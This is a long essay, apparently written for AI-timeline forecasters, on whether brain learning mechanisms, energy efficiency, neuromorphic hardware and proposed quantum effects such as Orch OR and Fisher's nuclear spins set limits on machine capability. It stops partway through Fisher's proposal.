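A language model has a fast store of its own, the keys and values that its self-attention layers save for each word. In linear attention, a simplified version of self-attention, the layer saves a key k and a value v by adding their product to a table of numbers W. This is Hebb's rule with η set to 1. If the keys don't overlap, applying W to a stored key returns exactly the value saved with it. The model can store a pair after one exposure, without changing any of its trained weights.

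It is hard for a language model to keep everything it reads in memory. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, stores about 0.33 megabytes for every token it reads. If someone's job produced five million words of messages, documents and conversation a year, the model would need about 2.2 terabytes of fast memory to keep a year's worth in context. Newer designs store less per token, but most still slow down as the input grows.

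Retrieval takes much less memory. The same five million words take up about 30 megabytes as plain text, and a program can search them and copy the relevant passages into the model's input. This works when the question resembles something in the notes, but less well when the lesson is spread over hundreds of small events that nobody thought worth writing down. Notes can lose a lot of information even within a short game, as GPT-6 Astra showed when it scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with notes alone.

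Developers who want the new information in the weights can use replay. In a 2019 comparison by van de Ven and Tolias, networks learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier digits, scored 20% because they recognised only the last pair. Networks that used replay, practising on imitations of the earlier digits while learning new ones, scored 91%. Networks trained on all ten digits together scored 98%.

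Replay works for language models too. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) continued training existing models on new text mixed with some old text, and these models performed as well as models retrained from scratch on all the old and new text. Old text made up 5% of the mix when the new text was similar and 25% when it was in a different language. Developers have an advantage over the brain here, because they can keep the original data and replay it exactly.

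Updating the weights during use is less advanced. Three results give an idea of where it stands:

- Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a passage as its own training material, update its weights and then answer questions without seeing the passage. It answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage as written. When it learned many passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.
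- Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and measured its score on older questions. The score fell by 89% when all the weights could change, and by 71% with a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. It fell by only 11% when training changed just the few memory slots that the new facts used most.
- Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation does for the same gain on a new task. They attribute this to learning from the model's own attempts, which keeps its behaviour closer to what it was.

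Lin's result resembles the hippocampal solution, since sparse changes are less likely to interfere with each other. But these tests used lists of facts or a few tasks, and they don't show that a model could update itself every day for six months in a job and get better at it without getting worse at anything else. An unsupervised update could also make a model less safe, so a developer would have to retest each changed copy.

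### Why backpropagation is hard to map onto neurons

Storing an experience doesn't solve credit assignment. If a tennis player hits the ball into the net, remembering the shot does not tell the brain which of its synapses to change. In an artificial network, backpropagation calculates an error e for each layer from the error of the layer above:

e = f′(u) × Wᵀe(above)

Here u is the layer's total input, f′ is the slope of its nonlinear function, and Wᵀ contains the weights to the layer above, used in reverse. Synapses carry signals one way, so the brain would need a separate set of feedback connections with strengths that match the forward ones. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

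Timing is another obstacle, because the errors are available only after the signal has passed through the whole network. Every neuron would therefore have to remember its earlier activity while new input kept arriving. For sequences, backpropagation has to run through the stored activity in reverse order. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) lists these problems and proposes a circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases for acting and learning.

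### Ways around the problem

Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if its feedback weights don't match its forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces Wᵀ, the transpose of the forward weights, with fixed random weights B. As the forward weights change in response to errors sent back through B, they come to resemble B enough that the error signals point in roughly the same direction as backpropagation's. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment worked as well as backpropagation, with about 2% error. On ImageNet photographs, Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that it had 93% error, compared with 71% for backpropagation in a network of the same kind. Methods that let the feedback weights learn to match the forward weights have since come close to backpropagation on ImageNet.

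Dendrites could hold the error separately from the neuron's ordinary signal. In one model that von Hünerbein and colleagues review, a dendrite predicts what the cell body will do, and teaching input pushes the cell body towards a better response. Each synapse on the dendrite then changes in proportion to

(activity of the cell body − activity the dendrite predicted) × input

All three quantities are available at the synapse. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that powerful, fully local learning requires separate compartments, but their argument applies to tissue, where each synapse has access only to nearby signals, and not to computers, which can send an exact error anywhere.

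Some evidence suggests that brains send error signals to individual neurons. In a 2023 preprint, Francioni and colleagues rewarded mice for raising the activity of some cortical neurons and lowering that of others. Signals in the neurons' outer dendrites differed between the two groups, and a single chemical broadcast could not produce that difference. Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) might use such signals. Madar and colleagues describe a model by Galloni and colleagues in which inhibition cancels the expected part of the feedback, so a plateau occurs only when some feedback remains. On handwritten digits, the model performed nearly as well as backpropagation.

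### Settle first, then learn

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, propose that a network learns by first settling into the activity it should have had, then changing its weights to make that activity more likely. They call this prospective configuration. In backpropagation, the weights change first and better activity follows.

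Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing, but still smells the salmon. Suppose one hidden neuron with activity h connects the sight to both expectations, and every weight starts at 1. Both predictions are then 1, and learning should lower only the prediction for sound.

Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound, but it also lowers the weight from the sight to the hidden neuron, which the sound and smell predictions share. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step lowers the sound prediction to 0.56 and the smell prediction to 0.75, although the smell prediction was already correct.

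In prospective configuration, the network holds the sound at 0 and the smell at 1, and lets h settle where the total mismatch is smallest:

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The minimum is at h = 2/3. Because h is now lower, the weight from the hidden neuron to the smell rises to compensate. If the step is large enough to bring the sound prediction down to the same 0.56, the smell prediction falls only to 0.90.

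Less interference of this kind would help any system that learns continually. Song and colleagues report that their method learns better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, and that it reproduces patterns from human and rat experiments. They mostly used small networks and simple images.

Researchers have since scaled up related methods. Predictive coding networks, which settle in this way, long did worse than backpropagation as they got deeper. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reported performance close to backpropagation's with 15 hidden layers on a reduced version of ImageNet. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a 10-layer network on the full-size photographs. Equilibrium propagation lets a network settle, nudges its output slightly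 towards the right answer, lets it settle again, and changes each weight according to the difference between the two states. In *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation*, Kubo (2026) found that adding dendrite-like branches improved the method's performance on harder sets of small images.

| Method | Test | Error | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Handwritten digits | about 2% | about 2% |
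| Feedback alignment | ImageNet, one guess | 93% | 71% |
| Equilibrium propagation with dendrites | Small clothing images | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Equilibrium propagation, predictive coding network | ImageNet, five guesses | 13.2% | 12.2% |

The last row removes the common objection that such methods work only on toy problems. But it gives developers no reason to switch, because the error is slightly higher and settling takes extra work on an ordinary chip. Kubo's two-layer networks take 120 steps to settle and 12 more after the nudge, while backpropagation in an ordinary network needs one pass forward and one back. ImageNet is also small by current standards, since training an image classifier takes perhaps a ten-millionth of the computation used for a leading language model. The evidence on language is thinner and less favourable. Launay and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with a version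 of feedback alignment, and the models did clearly worse than with backpropagation.

### Whether backpropagation is the better algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation and spent decades looking for a version the brain could use, suggested in 2023 that backpropagation may be better than the brain's own learning method. Language models store far more facts than any person knows, in perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain has. If he is right, engineers would gain little from learning how the brain assigns credit.

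But brains and language models face different learning problems. By the age of 32, a person has had at least 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, trained on about 150 tokens per parameter. Backpropagation may be very good at packing a lot of data into few weights and still be worse than the brain at learning from each experience when connections are plentiful. Hinton's comparison is good evidence that backpropagation packs data well, but it provides little evidence about how well it learns from each experience when connections are plentiful.

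If backpropagation is better than the brain's method of credit assignment, the brain's method gives forecasters no reason to predict a later date for machine capability. If the brain's method is better with little data, somebody may find a precise version of it, and machines could use it alongside backpropagation.

### Memory inside the cell

A minority of researchers think that memory is not stored in synapses. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that animals remember and calculate with quantities such as durations and distances, and that a molecule inside the neuron could store a number much more easily than a synaptic weight.

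The best evidence that a cell may learn timing internally comes from ferrets. Johansson and colleagues (2014) stimulated the input fibres of single cells in the cerebellum, then delivered a second signal a few tenths of a second later. The cells learned to pause at about the right moment, even though the direct stimulation provided no changing pattern of input to mark the time. Some of the timing therefore seems to arise inside the cell.

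A more famous experiment provides weaker evidence. Bédécarrats and colleagues (2018) gave sea slugs electric shocks, which made them withdraw for longer when touched. They then injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, which also began to withdraw for longer. But this is a general increase in sensitivity, which chemicals could transfer without carrying the memory of any particular event.

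Most neuroscientists still think long-term memory is stored in synapses, and the newest evidence supports this view. Memories last for years but proteins only for days, so something has to keep a strengthened synapse strong. One candidate was PKMζ, an enzyme that stays active after learning, but mice without it could still remember. *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* (Tsokas and Sacktor, 2026) explains that a related enzyme takes over in these mice. Removing both enzymes impaired lasting synaptic strengthening and long-term spatial memory.

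Even if Gallistel is right, a forecast should hardly change. If each of 10¹¹ neurons stored a million bits internally, the total would be 12.5 petabytes. That is much more than synapses need at five bits each, but less than large data centres hold, and storing a number takes no floating-point operations.

### Keeping one example and learning from few

BTSP passes the first of the four questions in CA1, and probably in the visual cortex, but it passes the second only in part. In Bittner and colleagues' mice, blocking the calcium channels that BTSP depends on reduced new place fields to about a fifth of their normal strength. BTSP's role in memory is untested, however, and the behavioural evidence for replay is better.

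The third question is easy to answer for BTSP. If about 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses each second and updating a trace takes 5 FLOP, the traces need 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Madar and colleagues estimate that plateaus that change synapses occur at most once for every 200 spikes. At that maximum rate, if every neuron spikes once per second and each of 10¹⁵ synapses takes 10 FLOP to update, the plateaus add 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Together, the traces and plateaus would raise Carlsmith's central estimate by 55%, which means a delay of about two months if machines have to match the brain's computation.

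The fourth question has different answers for one-trial storage and for learning from little data in general. Machines already have one-trial storage, in their input and in files. A child who has seen one okapi can recognise another from behind, because the child already knows how animals are built and how they look from different sides. A camera can store a picture of the first okapi but cannot recognise the second. BTSP could explain how the child remembers seeing the okapi, but it does not explain how the child learned about animals, so it is a poor reason to think that machines lack what lets people learn from so little data.

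Machines still lack a dependable way to turn months of experience into better weights while they work. Frequent retraining with replay may be a good enough substitute, especially for jobs that many copies share. Suppose a forecaster sees a 15% chance both that transformative AI needs more than this substitute and that finding a better method would take three years longer than everything else. The forecaster's average arrival date should then move about five months later. A published method that let a model learn from every working day for half a year, without losing its other skills, would remove most of that delay.

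## Energy use and brain-like hardware

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest AI data centres now have a capacity of around a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million brains. The size of the efficiency gap depends on how much computation the brain performs, so comparing power alone can make machines look more inefficient than they are.

### Where the brain saves energy

Neurons spike rarely, and a synapse does little signalling work until a spike arrives. An ordinary AI chip usually multiplies by every weight in a layer, even when the result hardly matters. But silent neurons still use energy. Maintaining the voltages that keep neurons ready to fire takes at least half of the brain's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025).

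The brain also stores information where it uses it, since a synapse both holds a weight and applies it. GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI, keep most of a model's weights in separate memory and fetch them repeatedly. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from such memory took about 640 trillionths of a joule, while multiplying two such numbers took about 4. A GPU can spread the energy used by each fetch across many users' requests by processing them in a batch.

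Synaptic strengths are imprecise, and low-precision arithmetic uses little energy. By Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit multiplication took less than a tenth of the energy of a 32-bit one. AI developers have already adopted low precision, and many models now run at 8 or even 4 bits.

Finally, neurons are slow. A digital circuit's energy use per operation rises roughly with the square of its voltage, and faster switching needs a higher voltage. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes a brain-inspired processor that runs at 150 megahertz on 0.5 volts or at 300 megahertz on 0.8 volts. By the square rule, the slower setting uses about 40% as much energy per operation. An AI company could also slow its chips down but would then need more of them, and chips cost far more than the electricity they use.

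### FLOP per joule

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives the brain an efficiency of

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision. The newer B200 reaches about 4.5 × 10¹² at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses is enough.

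| Assumed brain computation | Brain's FLOP per joule | Against an H100 at 16 bits | Against a B200 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 times worse | 9 times worse |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 36 times better | 11 times better |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,600 times better | 1,100 times better |

Estimates of the brain's energy efficiency relative to a chip vary by a factor of 10,000 depending on how much computation the brain is assumed to do, but only by a factor of about three depending on the chip and its precision. The claim that the brain is thousands of times more efficient than a chip therefore rests mostly on assuming a high estimate of what the brain computes.

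The chip figures also assume peak speed and leave out the power used by cooling and other equipment. GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the chips also reach only 40% of their peak speed, an H100 site delivers about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The brain's advantage in energy efficiency, if it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then grows from 36-fold to about 220-fold.

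Comparing energy per task avoids the brain estimate altogether. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in under two minutes. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* quotes an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA) of about 50 watt-hours of GPU electricity for a request that makes an AI agent reason at length, or two and a half hours of brain time. So if the same work would take a person a whole afternoon, the machine may already use less energy. (The person's brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling a body during that afternoon.)

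### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a ceiling on what 20 watts can do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It probably performs far fewer, because it uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each of the 10¹⁴ spikes that reach synapses every second, nearly 70 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Scaling up the seven-layer network that imitated a single neuron gives an estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. To reach that rate itself, the brain would have to operate within a factor of four of the physical limit, which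 is hard to believe of living tissue.

Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed this ceiling, but he does not consider the argument conclusive. The limit applies to erasing information, so a system that computed reversibly could in principle do more with the same energy. The limit also applies to the brain's own operations, and a computer might need more operations than the brain uses to imitate it.

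### Brain-like chips on small tasks

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's energy-saving features. Most contain many small units that have their own memory and send one another spikes. Their best results come from small sensing tasks, and those results depend heavily on which energy use the researchers count.

*Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) tested a system of 16 Intel Loihi 2 chips that detected machine faults from sound. The system separated normal from abnormal sounds almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. It used 0.043 millijoules per sample, compared with 5.35 on an Nvidia V100S, a GPU from 2019. This 125-fold advantage counts only dynamic energy, the extra energy used while computing. The Loihi system also draws about 16 watts when idle. Based on the published power figures, its total energy use is roughly 4.6 millijoules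 per sample when data arrive over a network, compared with 9.5 for the GPU. The advantage in total energy is therefore about twofold, or about twelvefold if the inputs are already loaded. The task needs only one chip, so a single-chip system would do better.

*End-to-End Radar and Communication Modulation Recognition with Neuromorphic Computing* (2026) shows the same pattern. The neuromorphic KA200 chip used 0.36 watts of dynamic power to identify radio signals, while an Nvidia RTX 3090 used 7.87 watts. The KA200 also used 11 watts of static power, but it was faster. With both taken into account, it used a quarter as much energy per signal as the RTX 3090.

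Moving data on and off a neuromorphic chip can also use a lot of energy. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that a SpiNNaker2 system used 10 to 100 times as much energy as ordinary processors for this step.

### Brain-like chips and language models

No spiking chip has yet run a competitive large language model. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues came closest in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), with a 370-million-parameter model that replaces most multiplication with addition. They ran one block of the model on a chip and estimated the energy use of the whole model. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024), Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues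 tested a non-spiking IBM chip that keeps all its weights beside its arithmetic units and works at low precision.

| Hardware and model | Accuracy | Joules per token | GPU baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | 39.8% on six tests (similar transformer: 41.1%) | 0.41 (estimate) | 0.72 to 0.79, small Jetson GPU |
| FPGA, SymbolicLight V2 | same trained model on both | 0.044 | 0.40, RTX 5090 |
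| NorthPole, 3 billion parameters | 29.2% on coding (16-bit version: 30.0%) | 0.024 | 0.052 (L4, 64 users) to 1.7 (H100, one user) |

Guessing would score about 33% on the six tests in the first row, so that model is far from useful. The baseline it was compared with also handled one request at a time, which wastes a GPU's energy. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a model with a billion parameters on an Nvidia H200, in batches of 16 requests. The model used 0.72 joules per token for long answers, which is less per parameter than the Loihi estimate.

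The FPGA comparison is also uneven, because the GPU ran at 32-bit precision while the FPGA used integers, and nobody had calibrated the two power sensors against each other. Spiking does not save energy by itself. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 2.8 joules per token for an earlier spiking model on a GPU, about three times as much as a GPT-2 model of similar size.

NorthPole has the strongest result, with an energy advantage of 73-fold over a GPU serving one user as quickly as possible, but only 2.2-fold over the most efficient GPU setting. It uses an older manufacturing process, which counts in the design's favour. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports running an 8-billion-parameter model with no loss of accuracy, averaging 56.8% on 19 tests against 56.4% for the original. A full rack produced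 up to 30,000 tokens a second on about 30 kilowatts, or about a joule per token for the whole system. The L4 GPU used 0.052 joules per token on a smaller model. Tripling that for the larger model, and again for the rest of the server, gives less than half a joule. GPUs serving many users therefore probably still use less energy per token, although each user waits longer for an answer.

Larger spiking models exist, but they run on GPUs. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) converted an existing transformer into models of 7 and 76 billion parameters that perform about as well as open transformers. The models' spike code is 69% silent, but the team ran it as ordinary whole numbers, so the energy saving is still a projection. Such projections are common. *SpikeBill* (2026) surveyed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models, and none reported energy measured on neuromorphic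 hardware.

Capacity is another obstacle. *SpikeToken* (Diez and Ghawaly, 2026) points out that each parameter of a language model needs its own synapse on a neuromorphic chip, and concludes that current hardware is not ready. Intel's Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has 128 billion synapses, enough for a small language model but not for one with a trillion parameters.

### What energy does to cost and numbers

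High energy use makes each copy of a machine more expensive to run and limits how many copies can run at once, but it does not stop the machine from doing a task. Suppose an AI worker needs as much computation as a brain and runs at the H100 site efficiency of 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Suppose also that electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, within the range Ostrovsky gives for the United States, and that the world's AI data centres have 30 gigawatts of capacity, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

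| Computation needed | Power per worker | Electricity per hour | Workers on 30 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 45 watts | under 1 cent | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4.5 kilowatts | $0.76 | 6.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 450 kilowatts | $76 | 67,000 |

An hour of work at $50 costs as much as 294 kilowatt-hours of electricity. An AI doing the same work could use nearly 15,000 times as much energy as the person's brain before its electricity cost as much as the wage. The electricity for the 50-watt-hour agent request costs less than a cent, or about 0.6 seconds of the person's pay.

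Chips cost more than electricity. At 40% of peak speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 2.5 H100s. If each rents for $3 an hour, the worker costs about $7.50 an hour, roughly ten times the cost of the electricity. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the worker would cost about $750 an hour, and the company would hire the person instead. Performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, so cheaper chips alone would take nearly seven years to bring $750 down to $50. If better algorithms also cut the computation threefold each year, the drop would take less than two years. Either way, the economic effects would come later than the ability itself.

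Robots are the main exception, because they have to carry their power supply. A 700-watt H100 would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in under three hours even if the robot never moved, while a 20-watt processor would last 100 hours. A robot can leave slow planning to a data centre, but it has to compute fast reactions on board. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes robotics and small devices as the natural use for neuromorphic chips today.

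### When power could limit growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If energy efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the power those chips need grows by

2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8-fold a year

At that pace, the total would rise from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 570 gigawatts at the end of 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's present average electricity generation. Few forecasters expect so much. Ostrovsky's extrapolation puts American AI data centres at 100 gigawatts by then, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all American industry in 2025. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, a growth rate of only about 25% a year.

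Growth in the power capacity of the largest individual sites may already be slowing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in operation, at 1,037 megawatts. The capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months, but the largest site that Epoch tracks for 2028 will have 2,263 megawatts, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Developers may still announce or expand other sites, so the largest site in 2028 could have more capacity than this.

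Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the power. He notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. A single training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant produces, but developers could split the run across several linked sites. The argument is convincing about price but less so about speed, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

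If the IEA's slower growth figure is right and power is the reason for it, physical compute would grow about 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4). With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would then grow 5.3-fold instead of 10.7-fold. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs another hundredfold increase in effective compute would expect to wait 2.8 years instead of 1.9, a delay of about ten months. Forecasts of automated research in 2027 would hardly change, because power is more likely to become the limit towards the end of the decade.

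Hardware that trained models on a tenth of the energy would provide nearly seven years of ordinary efficiency gains at once and, if power were the only limit, bring the date forward by about 1.4 years. Today's neuromorphic chips do not offer this saving, since developers train most models for these chips on GPUs and then transfer them.

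## Proposed quantum effects in the brain

People who estimate the brain's compute assume that a fast enough ordinary computer could do what the brain does. Carlsmith accepts this at the outset. A few scientists disagree because they think brains compute with quantum effects. If they are right, adding more ordinary chips might never be enough to match the brain.

Discussions of this idea often run together four claims:

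1. Quantum physics underlies all chemistry, including the brain's.
2. Some biological processes show quantum effects that a classical description misses.
3. The brain uses such effects to compute.
4. This computation gives people abilities that ordinary computers cannot match.

Quantum effects in the brain would be a bottleneck for AI only if the brain used them to compute. Quantum physics underlies chemistry, but it also underlies transistors. There is also good evidence for quantum effects in biology. In some enzymes, particles tunnel through energy barriers, and birds may sense magnetic fields through the spins of paired electrons. According to *What is quantum biology?*, experiments suggest that superpositions (combinations of two states at once) affect chemical reactions only under special conditions, such as ultrafast timescales.

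Even if the brain computed with quantum effects, an ordinary computer might still be able to do everything it does. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Entangled qubits cannot be described separately, and a full description of n of them takes 2ⁿ numbers. Ten qubits take 1,024 numbers, which any phone can handle, but 50 take about 10¹⁵, and 300 take more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer would fall behind only if the brain kept many qubits entangled and used them on a problem where entanglement helps.

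### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding does something no computer could do, however long it ran. His proposal needs new physics, not just ordinary quantum computing, because a quantum computer can only compute what an ordinary computer could compute given enough time.

His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any consistent set of rules F for proving statements about arithmetic, where a computer could apply the rules. Gödel constructed a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, then G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F is sound, G is true and F cannot prove it. Penrose reasons as follows:

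1. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning follows some program F.
2. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. The mathematician's reasoning is therefore not F, and the same argument works for any other program.

The standard reply is that the second step assumes the mathematician knows that F is consistent. Gödel's proof establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. If F describes the mathematician's own brain, it is too complicated for anyone to write down, let alone check. It may not even be consistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. Penrose offered a more elaborate version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and logicians and philosophers, including Solomon Feferman and David Chalmers, found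 gaps in that one too.

The argument would matter little to a forecaster even if it were correct. It concerns whether an idealised reasoner can be certain of one kind of statement, and useful research does not require that certainty. Programs subject to Gödel's theorem have already settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

### Collapse in microtubules

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this new physics occurs in the brain's microtubules. These are hollow cylinders, 24 nanometres wide, made of a protein called tubulin. They hold cells in shape and carry materials around them. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each tubulin can be in a superposition of two shapes, and many tubulins become entangled and compute together.

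In Penrose's view, a superposition of two arrangements of mass collapses to one of them without any outside disturbance, after a time

t = ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy it would take to separate the two arrangements. Orch OR treats each collapse as a moment of consciousness, and Penrose suggests that no algorithm could compute its outcome. Whether the theory explains consciousness is a separate question from what machines can do, since an AI could transform the economy without having any experiences.

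More tubulins mean a larger E and a faster collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that the original version had 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins collapsing every 25 milliseconds. Since 2014 the theory has also allowed collapses after 10⁻⁷ seconds. These are easier to protect from disturbance but require about 10¹⁵ tubulins, one ten-thousandth of the brain's total, to act as one.

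An experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy tested the collapse itself. In a related theory by Lajos Diósi, collapse jostles charged particles, which should then give off faint radiation. Donadi and colleagues (2021) monitored a germanium detector for 62 days and found too little radiation for the simplest version of the theory to be correct. In 2022 Derakhshani and colleagues applied this result to microtubules and concluded that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on that version. Penrose's own proposal does not predict the radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out. The experiment involved no biological tissue, so even a positive result would have supported only the physics that Orch OR assumes, not its claims about brains.

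### How long a superposition could last

A superposition is useful for computing only while it stays isolated. In a process called decoherence, nearby particles respond differently to its two states and carry away information about which state it is in, and it soon behaves like an ordinary system in one state or the other.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, published the following year in *Physical Review E*, calculated how quickly it would happen in the brain. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane. Collisions with other ions or with water would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a spike takes around a thousandth of a second. For a microtubule, Tegmark considered a kink in its electrical polarisation that is in two places at once,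 and estimated

time ≈ a³ × √(mkT) / (N × g × q² × s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion, m is that ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of charges in the superposition, g is the constant in the law of electrical force, q is the charge of one ion, and s is the distance between the two positions. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

In 2002 Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that this was not their model and recalculated the time:

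| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A kink in two places | A protein in two shapes |
| Separation s | At least 24 nanometres | About the width of an atomic nucleus |
| Electrical influence | About 1,000 charges | The protein's uneven charge (its dipole) |
| Weakening by the surrounding medium | None | Tenfold |
| Time before decoherence | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

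They added that a gel around the microtubules might extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds, long enough to matter to a neuron.

Most of the disagreement is about the separation, s. The decoherence time is inversely proportional to s, and Hagan and colleagues used a value about ten million times smaller than Tegmark's, which accounts for seven of the eight or nine orders of magnitude between the two results. They are right that Tegmark analysed a different model, but a separation the width of a nucleus is hard to reconcile with a protein changing shape. Their gravitational calculation starts from a shape change that moves each half of a tubulin by about a tenth of its radius, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. Putting that distance into their decoherence formula shortens the time about 200,000-fold, to between 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, which is well short of the 10⁻⁷ seconds that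 even the faster version of Orch OR needs.

Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings, when experience shows the opposite. The criticism is fair, but they acknowledge that their corrected formula has the same problem. Rosa and Faber checked both papers in *Quantum Models of Mind* and disagreed with parts of each. They concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but that Tegmark had not ruled out every kind of quantum process in the brain.

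### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher looked for something in the brain that could avoid rapid decoherence. An atomic nucleus has a property called spin, which makes it a tiny magnet and interacts only weakly with its surroundings. Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, settled on phosphorus, because hydrogen and phosphorus are the only common elements in the body whose nuclei have the simplest kind of spin, which electric fields do not disturb. The proposal has four steps:

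1. An enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphorus atoms into two phosphate ions and leaves their nuclear spins entangled.
2. The phosphates join calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Two clusters that each contain one of the entangled phosphates are then entangled too.
3. Neurons take up the clusters when they recycle the packets that hold neurotransmitter.
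4. Whether two clusters bind depends on their spins. Bound clusters break up and release calcium, which makes the neuron more likely to release neurotransmitter. Distant neurons could then fire in a correlated way.

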